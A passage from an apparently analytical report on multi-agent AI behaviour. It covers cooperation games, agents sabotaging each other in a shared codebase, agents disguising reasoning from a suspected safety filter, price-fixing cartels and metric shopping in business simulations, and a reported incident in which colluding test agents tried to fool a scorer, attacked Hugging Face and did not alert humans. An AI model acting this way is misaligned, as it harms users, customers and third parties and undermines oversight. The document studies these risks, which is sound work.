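Anagnostides and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary gradient learners in potential games, where a single function describes what every player gains by changing its own action. Staying close to equilibrium can still be bad for the players. The one-round queue game is a potential game whose only equilibrium is mutual flooding, so learners that track the equilibrium will flood as long as slow drift leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. For games in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no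 efficient method can guarantee tracking a Nash equilibrium, because finding one can be too hard even when the game never changes.

### A prisoner's dilemma with fast seasons

Seasonal changes in payoffs can also sustain cooperation that would die out under the average payoffs. *Cooperate or Not Cooperate in Predictable but Periodically Varying Situations?* (Babajanyan, Lin and Cheong, 2020) models two populations whose members play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, as agents for buyers and agents for sellers might. The payoffs oscillate many times while the populations change only a little. Averaged over an oscillation, the payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperators would normally die out.

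If all the payoffs rise and fall in step, the oscillations cancel and cooperators do die out. If at least two payoffs are out of phase, the effects may not cancel, because the shares of cooperators fluctuate too, and high payoffs can regularly coincide with high shares. Let x and y be the shares of cooperators in the two populations, smoothed over one oscillation. In one example, they follow

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.6y(1 − y) − 0.1)

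dy/dt = y(1 − y)(x(1 − x) − 0.2)

Cooperators in the first population increase while y is between 21% and 79%, and those in the second increase while x is between 28% and 72%. If x starts at 70% and y at 25%, the two shares cycle indefinitely. If both start at 50%, or if x starts at 90% and y at 80%, cooperators die out in both populations, so starting with more cooperators can be worse for cooperation.

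The conditions are demanding. The payoffs must stop following the order of a prisoner's dilemma for part of each season. In this version of the model, the terms that the oscillations add (0.6 and 1) must also be more than four times the average disadvantage of cooperating (0.1 and 0.2). Mutual defection remains stable throughout, so a large enough shock could end the cycle permanently.

### Language-model groups after a shock

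*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a simulated orchard of six trees. Apples grew back faster when more remained on a tree, and a tree disappeared once someone took its last apple. In each of nine scenarios, one to three shocks removed every apple on trees with more than one, each with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A bot also harvested without restraint throughout. Only some groups could communicate. The GPT-4 agents answered 20 reflection questions after each scenario and carried the lessons forward.

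The researchers scored each group on four indicators: apples, trees, equality and how often the agents obtained food. A score of 1 meant doing as well as an undisturbed baseline. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean,

ρ = 4/(1/ρ₁ + 1/ρ₂ + 1/ρ₃ + 1/ρ₄),

which gives most weight to the worst one. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 combine to 0.57, whereas their ordinary average is 0.81.

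People's scores stayed high as the shocks grew more severe. The scores of GPT-4 agents that couldn't communicate fell sharply, even though the agents had notes from earlier scenarios. When the agents could communicate, their scores held up better and fell sharply only when shocks were both frequent and severe. The GPT-4 groups used up the orchard in under 250 steps. People then played a harder version, with 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. In it, groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario, and about 60% of the trees survived on average. People tended to leave at least one apple on each tree, a rule they didn't need to change after a shock.

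However, a group that overharvested even without shocks would score badly in this comparison, as would one that recovered poorly. The comparison used one baseline for all groups, based on the typical undisturbed behaviour of people and GPT-4 agents together. Comparing each group with its own undisturbed runs would separate the two problems.

GPT-4 is also an old model. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a similar orchard with hidden rules about which apples were worth most and which grew back fastest. Teams of five copies of the same model played five trials of up to 400 steps under one set of rules, then faced new rules. The agents could not communicate but kept notes between trials. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard, including teams of Opus 5.5, the best performer.

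In a second game, apples grew only if agents cleaned a river, and the agents had to discover what their tools did. They did nearly all their learning about tool combinations in the first two trials. Several models then earned less in later trials, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In a mixed team, one cooperative agent kept the river clean to its own detriment. The agents adapted to the physical rules but not to the social problem of sharing the cleaning. The rules stayed the same within each set of five trials, so the experiment shows how agents handle unfamiliar conditions, not how they react when familiar ones change.

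### Exploiting a delay

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found agents whose adaptation did harm. Two copies of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 played a prisoner's dilemma with the queue game's values for T, R and P. They could change their action every second for 60 seconds, but a change took effect and became visible to the partner only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The prompt told each agent about the delay and asked it to maximize its own reward, but did not mention exploiting the delay. The researchers ran ten trials for each delay and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds.

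In both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed. Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell as the delay increased. In one trial with a 5-second delay, an agent noted that its partner had not retaliated, took this as a sign of patience, and defected again.

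Nishimoto and colleagues explain the U shape by two opposing effects. A longer delay postpones retaliation, which makes defection more tempting. It also slows the back-and-forth retaliation that follows, so fewer rounds occur. They built a simple agent that usually played tit for tat and otherwise defected with a probability that grew with the delay. With suitable settings, it produced the same shape.

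The decline at moderate delays fits earlier evidence that people cooperated more when they could react faster. The recovery at long delays is less certain because the trials lasted only 60 seconds. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect at second 20, the partner's reply at second 40, and the reply to that at second 60, when the trial ends. Longer trials would show whether cooperation recovers or whether retaliation had too little time to build up. The personality prompts may also matter, since they made every agent highly agreeable, and the agents often returned to cooperation soon after defecting.

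### Ignoring the stakes

The clearest evidence of failure to adapt comes from Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and must together pay in 120, or face a set probability, called the risk, of losing what they kept. The researchers ran 3,950 games with five models and varied the risk from 0 to 1. If every player pays a fair share of 20 units, each keeps the other 20. If nobody pays, each keeps all 40 with a probability of 1 minus the risk. The group therefore does best on average by paying nothing when the risk is below 1/2, and by just reaching the target when it is above 1/2. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

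When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models paid almost the same below a risk of 1/2 as above it, with a difference of at most 0.2 units. Strong risk aversion could explain this at any positive risk, but it cannot explain why four models also paid at zero risk, when a contribution helps nobody. The table shows the average total that each player paid.

| Model | Usual prompt, risk 0 | Goal stated, risk 0 | Goal stated, risk 0.1 | Goal stated, risk 0.9 |
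|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The "goal stated" prompt used neutral wording and told each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. Neutral wording alone changed little. With the goal stated, most models stopped paying at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk.

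For some models, lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. In separate calls, the researchers asked agents whether paying the fair share or paying nothing would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but they did not change their contributions.

The agents did respond to other players. In 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. In the games where partners always contributed a fixed amount, the kind of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5%, compared with half for a player that always made the most profitable choice. When the partners never contributed, Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 11 units by contributing after the target had become unreachable.

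The risk stayed fixed within each game, so these results show that the agents were insensitive to different conditions, not that they reacted slowly to a change. Replacing a group member did cause failures. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one Gemini agent, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents paid only their exact shares, so the group fell short when Qwen didn't pay in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok agents paid more than they needed to, so they could still reach the target after the same replacement.

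## How agents become rivals without being told to compete

In most of the games described so far, the payoffs set the agents against one another from the start. Agents in ordinary use get a task instead of a payoff table, and their users may not know that other agents are working in the same environment. Rivalry can still arise from their tasks, the resources they share or how they react to one another. It counts as emergent competition if nobody told the agents to compete.

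An agent competes when it acts to stop another agent from getting something, or to get it first. If two coding agents overwrite each other's files because neither has noticed the other, the interference is accidental. It becomes competition once one notices the other and starts locking files to keep it out. In assigned competition, agents are instructed to beat their rivals, so only their tactics can be surprising. In collusion, agents cooperate to benefit themselves in ways that harm outsiders.

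### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave agents tasks that could not all succeed. It put three copies of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and told them to rewrite the same Python backend, the server side of an application, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

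People had given the agents incompatible instructions, but the task didn't require them to compete. The agents kept undoing one another's work and, whichever model they ran on, quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They blocked one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own code, and the sabotage became more aggressive. Any of them could have asked which language was wanted instead of assuming hostility and escalating.

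Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to go on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way |
| Not settled | The agents reached none of these outcomes |

In the Mythos 5 runs, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved when time ran out. Groups running Opus 4.8 or either of the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic says the older models got these results because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

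Truces often began when the agents realized the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left apologies in text files or the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

The 98% figure describes how episodes ended, and many were far from peaceful before that. Agents running the Mythos models often locked the others out first. In some episodes, the winner then reversed the lockout and the group agreed on a truce. This is one breakdown followed by one recovery, not a cycle. The unsettled episodes are harder to classify because a conflict still going after four hours might have ended in the fifth.

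A truce can also leave users worse off than they would expect. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a tournament comparing how well the application performed in each language. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the work their users had asked for, under a deal no user had approved.

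### Misread intentions

Agents can come into this kind of conflict even when their tasks are compatible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a case from the company's own use of Mythos 5, in which the agents were only solving maths problems. A software fault sometimes started several agents in the same directory, where they shared files and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many of the agents killed the others' processes and tried to protect their own, for example by disguising them or launching decoys.

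Some of them also wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for keywords and stopping their processes, so they began to reason in a disguised vocabulary. This could not have helped, because other agents were killing their processes.

A process can stop because it crashed or hit a time limit, or because another agent mistook it for a duplicate or attacked it. Retaliation makes sense only after an attack. But if an agent retaliates against a peer that was only removing a supposed duplicate, the peer has real evidence of an attack, and if it retaliates, it will confirm the first agent's belief that it was attacked. A single accident can start a long exchange this way, as the mistaken flood in round 3 did for the two tit-for-tat players.

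In the code-migration experiment, the agents' misreading of one another and their incompatible tasks both contributed to the sabotage. Repeating the experiment with every agent knowing the others' instructions from the start would separate these causes, because any remaining sabotage could not come from ignorance of those instructions.

### Scarce capacity and identical agents

Agents that share limited capacity have a reason to crowd one another out, even if their tasks are compatible and none of them misunderstands anything. For example, if ten agents each send one request a second to a server that picks requests at random, each gets a tenth of the capacity. If one agent sends 30 a second while the others still send one, it gets 30/39, or 77%. Once all ten send 30, each gets a tenth again, and the server receives 30 times as many requests as it did at first.

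In one run, Anthropic's job-queue agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117. It is debatable whether the agents were competing or only interfering with each other. An agent may poll quickly just to get its own job through, without considering that it is crowding others out. If it slows down when the other agents' traffic disappears, it was at least responding to congestion, though it might not know that other agents caused it.

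Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. In another of its experiments, 45 agents with a common goal each had their own machine and shared a forum. They looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, built tools to help, and began to specialize in particular kinds of flaw. They had little reason to compete, since one agent's success did not prevent another's.

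Congestion gets worse when the agents are copies of one model, because copies in similar situations tend to do the same thing at the same time. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of the code. This tendency may also explain why all the agents defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If ten agents each have a 10% chance of defecting in a given round, the chance that they all defect together is one in ten when they always decide alike, compared with one in ten billion when they decide independently.

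Agents that always act alike gain nothing by defecting. In the queue game, they earn 3 each if they all cooperate and 1 each if they all defect. None can earn the 5 for defecting against a cooperator, because the other player will defect too. An agent that treats its copies as independent opponents will overlook this link between their choices.

### Rewards for relative success

Training or instructions can also make agents care about finishing ahead of others. If each agent in the queue game is scored by how far it finishes ahead of the other, a lone defector gets +5 and a lone cooperator gets −5, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give 0. The pair no longer does better by cooperating than by defecting, so repeating the game gives neither agent a reason to cooperate.

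Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the testing company Andon Labs, scores agents in roughly this way. Each agent manages a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and can email them. According to the instructions quoted by Anthropic, each agent must maximize its profits relative to the others', and after a year only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue, while the rest will be shut down. The agents were therefore told to compete, but they were not told to fix prices or lie.

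Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. Anthropic reports that in a later contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 set out to fix prices. It sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and even after accounting for that, it colluded more than twice as often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes other business simulations in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude.

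If two sellers care only about their lead over each other, a price floor doesn't help either of them, because it raises both profits equally. But one seller can get ahead by proposing a floor and undercutting it once the other agrees. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

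According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the Arena, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. If all 11 breaches came from the six Arena runs for which the article gives Opus 5's refunds, at least one run contained more than one breach. The agents may have resumed cooperating between breaches, or Opus 5 may have betrayed two partners once each. An analyst would need the partners and dates of each agreement to tell whether the agents were cycling between strategies.

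Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 traces some of this behaviour to the previous model, Opus 4.7, which was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and says this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. The new model did not repeat the misconduct, but it made less money, fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

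The explanation fits the lying better than it fits the cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. The decline may partly reflect its weaker negotiating, since forming a cartel requires negotiation. If the agent's task is to make as much money as it can, special training isn't needed to explain why it joins a cartel.

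Future training could create other rivalries. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Anderson argues that if developers trained agents in groups and rewarded each for how much it seemed to have contributed, the agents would have an incentive to claim credit for others' work, or to hide their own work so that others couldn't claim it. Agents trained only to cooperate might instead defer too readily to the group and collude. These are predictions, and the Arena is at best indirect evidence for them.

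### Whose benefit counts as cooperation?

In a market, competition among agents is often desirable and cooperation harmful, as when the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment agreed on minimum prices. Every seller paid a wholesale price of 10. If buyers go to whoever is cheapest, a seller charging 14 can take the whole market from its rivals by charging 13.99, and they can undercut it in turn, until the price is just above 10. One agent anticipated this in the first round and wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

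Sellers who keep prices up are cooperating with each other at the buyers' expense. If 100 buyers each pay 14 instead of 10, the sellers gain 400 and the buyers lose 400. Sol's one-cent cut betrayed its partners, but it also gave customers a very small part of the competition they were supposed to get.

The sellers still matched one another's prices without the private channel, but fully competitive sellers would also do so, at a price close to 10. The margin above the wholesale price is better evidence of collusion than matching is. Sellers can reach a high margin without messages or a language model, as the pricing programs did when they learned to charge above the competitive level.

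The same difficulty affects the best-known counter-evidence. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, from April 2026, found that agents running Gemini Pro tended to cooperate in two games that were not zero-sum. In the first, agents bid for a resource and each received a share proportional to its bid, much as agents that poll a server get a share of its capacity. Suppose the resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 after subtracting their bids. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9.

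Whether that benefits anyone else depends on where the bids go. Everybody gains if agents send fewer requests to an overloaded server, because those requests are wasted. Bids, however, are paid to the operator, who in this example receives 0.2 instead of 1, so the agents' combined gain of 0.8 comes entirely out of the operator's income.

In the second game, a Cournot game, each agent chose a quantity. The payoffs match those of two sellers who have no production costs and face a price of 15 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each sells 5 units and earns 25. The agents learned to sell 3.75 each, which raises the price from 5 to 7.5 and each seller's profit to about 28.1. The paper calls this outcome the social optimum, but its measure includes only the agents' payoffs. The sellers together gain 6.25, while buyers lose 21.9 on the standard measure of their benefit, which is the difference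 between the most they would have paid and what they do pay.

So an analyst has to define cooperation relative to a named group. The analyst can list everyone the agents affect, including customers, operators and the agents' own users, and check who gains when the agents stop competing. The agents have solved a social dilemma if everyone on the list gains, but they have colluded if they gain at the expense of people who were relying on them to act independently.

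The agents in these simulations sometimes recognized that price-fixing could be illegal and pursued it anyway. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then did it, calling it market stabilization. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognized that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and later proposed price floors.

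Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the same model ended 98% of its code-migration conflicts in a truce and formed cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations. The prompts were very different, but in both settings the agents had to work out what the others wanted and make a deal with them. Agents that negotiate better may therefore reach more truces and also form more cartels.

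### How much weight the cooperative results can bear

The April 2026 results in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* also depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to consider only the current round converged on the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximize their total over several rounds, without further advice, changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they had started. The prompt for cooperative play in the bidding game explained that everyone would save money if all bid lower. It also told the agent to signal its willingness to cooperate, match low bids and punish exploitation, so an agent that cooperated was following a strategy it had been given.

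The paper attributes the cooperation largely to fairness. It models each agent as maximizing its own profit plus a weight θ times the other's profit, and estimates θ from the quantities chosen. Leaving out a further term for the difference between the two quantities, the estimate for the Cournot game is

θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y,

where x is the agent's own quantity and y the other's. In round 1 both chose 5, so θ was 0. In round 2 one agent cut its quantity to 4, which gives 0.4, and by round 5 both had reached 3.75, where θ is 1.

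In a test of how the game ended, an agent's θ fell to 0.6 in round 9 and to 0 in round 10, the last round, when it chose the quantity that earned it the most. An agent that valued the other's profit for its own sake would still have valued it then, so much of the earlier restraint looks like an investment in future profits. Fairness may still have played some part, because agents that could see only the total of the others' quantities acted erratically, even though they needed only the total to calculate their profit. Agents also switched abruptly from cooperation to selfish play when their valuations differed widely.

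Both this study and the code-migration experiment used copies of one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. Mixed groups should be less likely to fail all at once, but they may find it harder to agree on a truce than copies, which reason alike. The Arena does mix models, and its agents broke many of their agreements, but they had been told to outperform one another. Repeating the code-migration test with each agent running a different company's model would be more informative.

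The set-up was also unusually permissive, because the agents could take away one another's access to the shared machine, which a careful operator would not allow. Without that power, no agent could have ended the conflict by locking the others out, though they could still have kept overwriting one another's work. Agents may also act differently in a simulation than they would in real use. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", so it might behave better when the customers are real. But it refused to commit insurance fraud even in the simulation, so it did not treat everything there as permissible.

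Agents have also come into conflict in real use. Anthropic based the code-migration test on behaviour it had seen there, and its monitoring, which covers most internal traffic, found one turf war involving Mythos 5, the one over the maths problems. Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare across its traffic, but most of those agents probably had no rival within reach. An operator about to put several agents on one codebase needs to know how often conflicts occur when agents share a workspace. If agents had accidentally shared a workspace in 20 sessions out of a million, for example, one turf war would mean a conflict in one of every 20 shared workspaces, even though the rate across all sessions was one in a million.

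## Objectives that emerge in a group of agents

An emergent objective is an outcome that a group of agents reliably pursues although no designer or user assigned it. For example, selling agents that agree on a minimum price keep prices high although nobody asked them to. The group may have its own objective of keeping prices high, or each seller may just be pursuing profit, with high prices as the means. It is hard to decide when the group, and not just its members, is pursuing something.

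### The argument and its weak points

The case for attributing such an objective to a group runs as follows:

1. The group reaches the same outcome even when something disturbs it.
2. No designer or user assigned that outcome.
3. The members' separate objectives do not explain why the group reaches it.
4. Therefore the group pursues an objective of its own.

Premise 1 is too weak as it stands. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. A thermostat comes closer to trying, because it switches the heater on and off as the room's temperature changes. But if an electrician mistakenly wires it to a cooler, it will switch the cooler on whenever the room gets too cold. An agent trying to keep the room warm would change its rule.

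In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) build this difference into their definition of an agent. Something is an agent with respect to a utility function (a score for each outcome) if it always follows a policy with the highest expected score, given how the rest of the world works. This condition alone would make everything an agent, since any behaviour maximizes a score that is the same for every outcome. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two circumstances, which the thermostat's does not. They also prove that, under certain conditions on how the group is described, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if all its members would keep the same rules however the rest of the world worked.

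Language-model agents try another approach when they read that the first has failed. For premise 1, this should count as a change in their rules, even though their weights are fixed and so in one sense their rules never change.

Premise 2 depends on what counts as assigning an outcome. If a developer rewards agents in training for passing tests, and they later pass one by cheating, the developer assigned the pass but not the cheating. Hardly any objective is emergent if "assigned" covers everything that training ever rewarded, but nearly everything an agent does beyond its prompt could be emergent if the term covers only written instructions.

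Hammond and colleagues raise a difficulty for premise 3. They hold that a group's objectives supervene on its members' objectives, meaning the group's objectives could not differ unless some member's did. If so, anyone who knew the members' objectives and how they interacted could explain the outcome, and premise 3 would never be true. Premise 3 can be true only if it excludes just those explanations in which each member is already trying to bring about the outcome or gains from doing its part.

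A common design for learning programs meets this narrower condition. One part, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and the other, the actor, picks the action the critic rates highest. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high rating, so neither has the reward itself as its objective. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, the pair can still be described correctly as a single agent that maximizes the reward. The pair fails premise 2 because engineers designed it to do this, but a combination can evidently have an objective that neither part has.

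### Is it only a convenient description?

People say that a company wants to expand without assuming that it has a mind. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this way of speaking, and consider a group an agent if describing it as one correctly predicts what it does when somebody intervenes.

They tried this in a simulation where 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the result by treating each country as one agent with the utility

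U = Aq − Bq² − DW²

A country modeled as a single agent chooses pollution q = A/(2B) − (D/B)W, where W is the world total and A, B and D are constants for that country. When each country used a median vote, the prediction error was 88.6% smaller than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's, so the convenient description of a country as a single agent can be false.

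Some writers treat a group's objectives as more than a convenient way to describe its behavior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit to suggest that a group of AI agents, such as a fully automated company, may have motives distinct from those of its members. It adds that market forces could produce such systems without anyone planning them.

An operator can use a successful prediction without settling this dispute, but the prediction's success does not establish premise 3. For example, treating a country as one agent works under median voting because the vote combines what the citizens want, and their wishes explain the result.

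### A market and a crowd

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a minute, and buyers send 180 − 20p requests a minute when the price is p dollars. At $4 they send exactly 100. Every minute a pricing program raises the price by one cent for each request above capacity and lowers it by one cent for each request below. If demand rises to 220 − 20p, buyers send 140 requests at the $4 price. The price then climbs to nearly $6 over 20 minutes, which brings usage back to within one request of 100.

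This market recovers from the shock as a thermostat would, but whoever wrote the pricing rule presumably wanted a full server, so premise 2 fails. If competing sellers replace the program, each raising its price when it has a queue and cutting it when it has idle capacity, then nobody has set a full server as the goal. But each seller's interest in profit explains its prices, and the prices explain the full server, so premise 3 fails instead. The test used by Jørgensen and colleagues is easier to pass than the four-step argument, and they could still count this market as an agent because the sellers would change their rules in other circumstances.

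When each agent does whatever most of the others did in the previous round, the group keeps the majority's behaviour, without favouring either cooperation or defection. In a group of 100 such agents, if 60 start by cooperating, all 100 soon cooperate. If 30 are then forced to defect for one round, the group returns to cooperation. If 60 are forced to defect, all 100 defect from then on.

Groups of language models can also regulate themselves with very little feedback. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten agents each guess a number, without communicating, so that the sum would match a hidden target. They learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the sum jumps by 50 and may overshoot, so they need to respond differently. When the prompt gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what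 the others might do, the agents took on stable, complementary roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) stresses that shared alignment with the target and complementary roles predicted success only in combination. These groups were more than separate guessers, but Riedl had given them their objective, so it was not emergent.

### The Hugging Face incident

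In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of how the agents behaved. The three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

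The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once, each meant to work alone. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Stuck agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between July 8 and July 13.

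Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce a passing answer for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others reserved shared files, vetoed one another's plans and later signed their messages to prevent impersonation. On July 11 hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face, mostly hoping to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

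Agents often wrote of their "peers" and the "collective", and most shared what they found even when sharing didn't help with their own task. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the results. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another agent promised to run such an experiment because "We should obey collective", then tried to delay, and agreed again when a third agent pressed it.

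Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues could not establish how this behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded those questions. They also could not question the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also relied on to read most of the transcripts. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled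 them. They judged that the group reached milestones a single agent probably could not have, but said that only further experiments could show how hard those milestones were.

### A goal of the group, or the same goal many times over?

If the group had an objective of its own, the best candidate is getting the scorer to pass work that should have failed. The agents kept pursuing this through several disruptions. After OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board on July 6, agents set up new ones two days later. The founder of the main board passed its notes to a successor with more budget. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped answering, a teammate announced a countdown to allow for a veto, then took over. As the attack on Hugging Face wound down without useful results, the remaining agents went back to trying to break into the software store. These events support Premise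 1 reasonably well.

Premise 2 holds for the cheating because the agents were told they would fail if they used anything but the intended flaw. However, OpenAI had assigned the underlying objective of passing the task.

The case for a group objective fails at premise 3. Analysis agents tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several per agent.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
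|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these tags closely, but the first two rows would have to be badly wrong to overturn the conclusion that almost every agent had its own reason to join. OpenAI's figures also support this conclusion. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had ever solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. If the group had been recruiting for a goal of its own, agents with solvable tasks should have appeared more often. However, they may never have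 found the board, because they had less reason to look for it.

The self-sacrifice is only slightly harder to explain by the agents' individual objectives. Many of the volunteers thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Suppose such an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. It will volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1/300 of its own, so an individual objective that includes a small concern for peers is enough to explain the choice.

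The incident looks like many agents with the same objective and a general readiness to help one another. A strategy emerged, along with an organization to carry it out. The best evidence that new objectives also emerged is that agents often joined existing projects without working out whether these would help them, and had only a vague idea of what they would gain from Hugging Face. An agent that takes on a project because others are already working on it is closer to having acquired a new objective from the group.

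### Safe members and unsafe groups

A group can be more dangerous than its members without having a goal of its own. Anderson points out that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as accepting correction, and may have dangerous capabilities that none of them has.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that agents can have a capability together that none of them has alone. Suppose one agent can read a file that links patient numbers to names, and another can read test results listed by patient number. Neither can find out who has which illness, but together they can. A check of what each agent can reach alone will pass both. The proof needs only three capabilities, two of which unlock the third when combined. It covers only what a group can do, not what it will try to do.

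*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Ten were consulting projects based on real US enforcement cases. One of these was about raising a bank's profits, and was based on a case in which a lender had done so by discriminating. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals, but their proposals scored 2.92 points lower for ethics than those of single agents, on a 1-to-7 scale.

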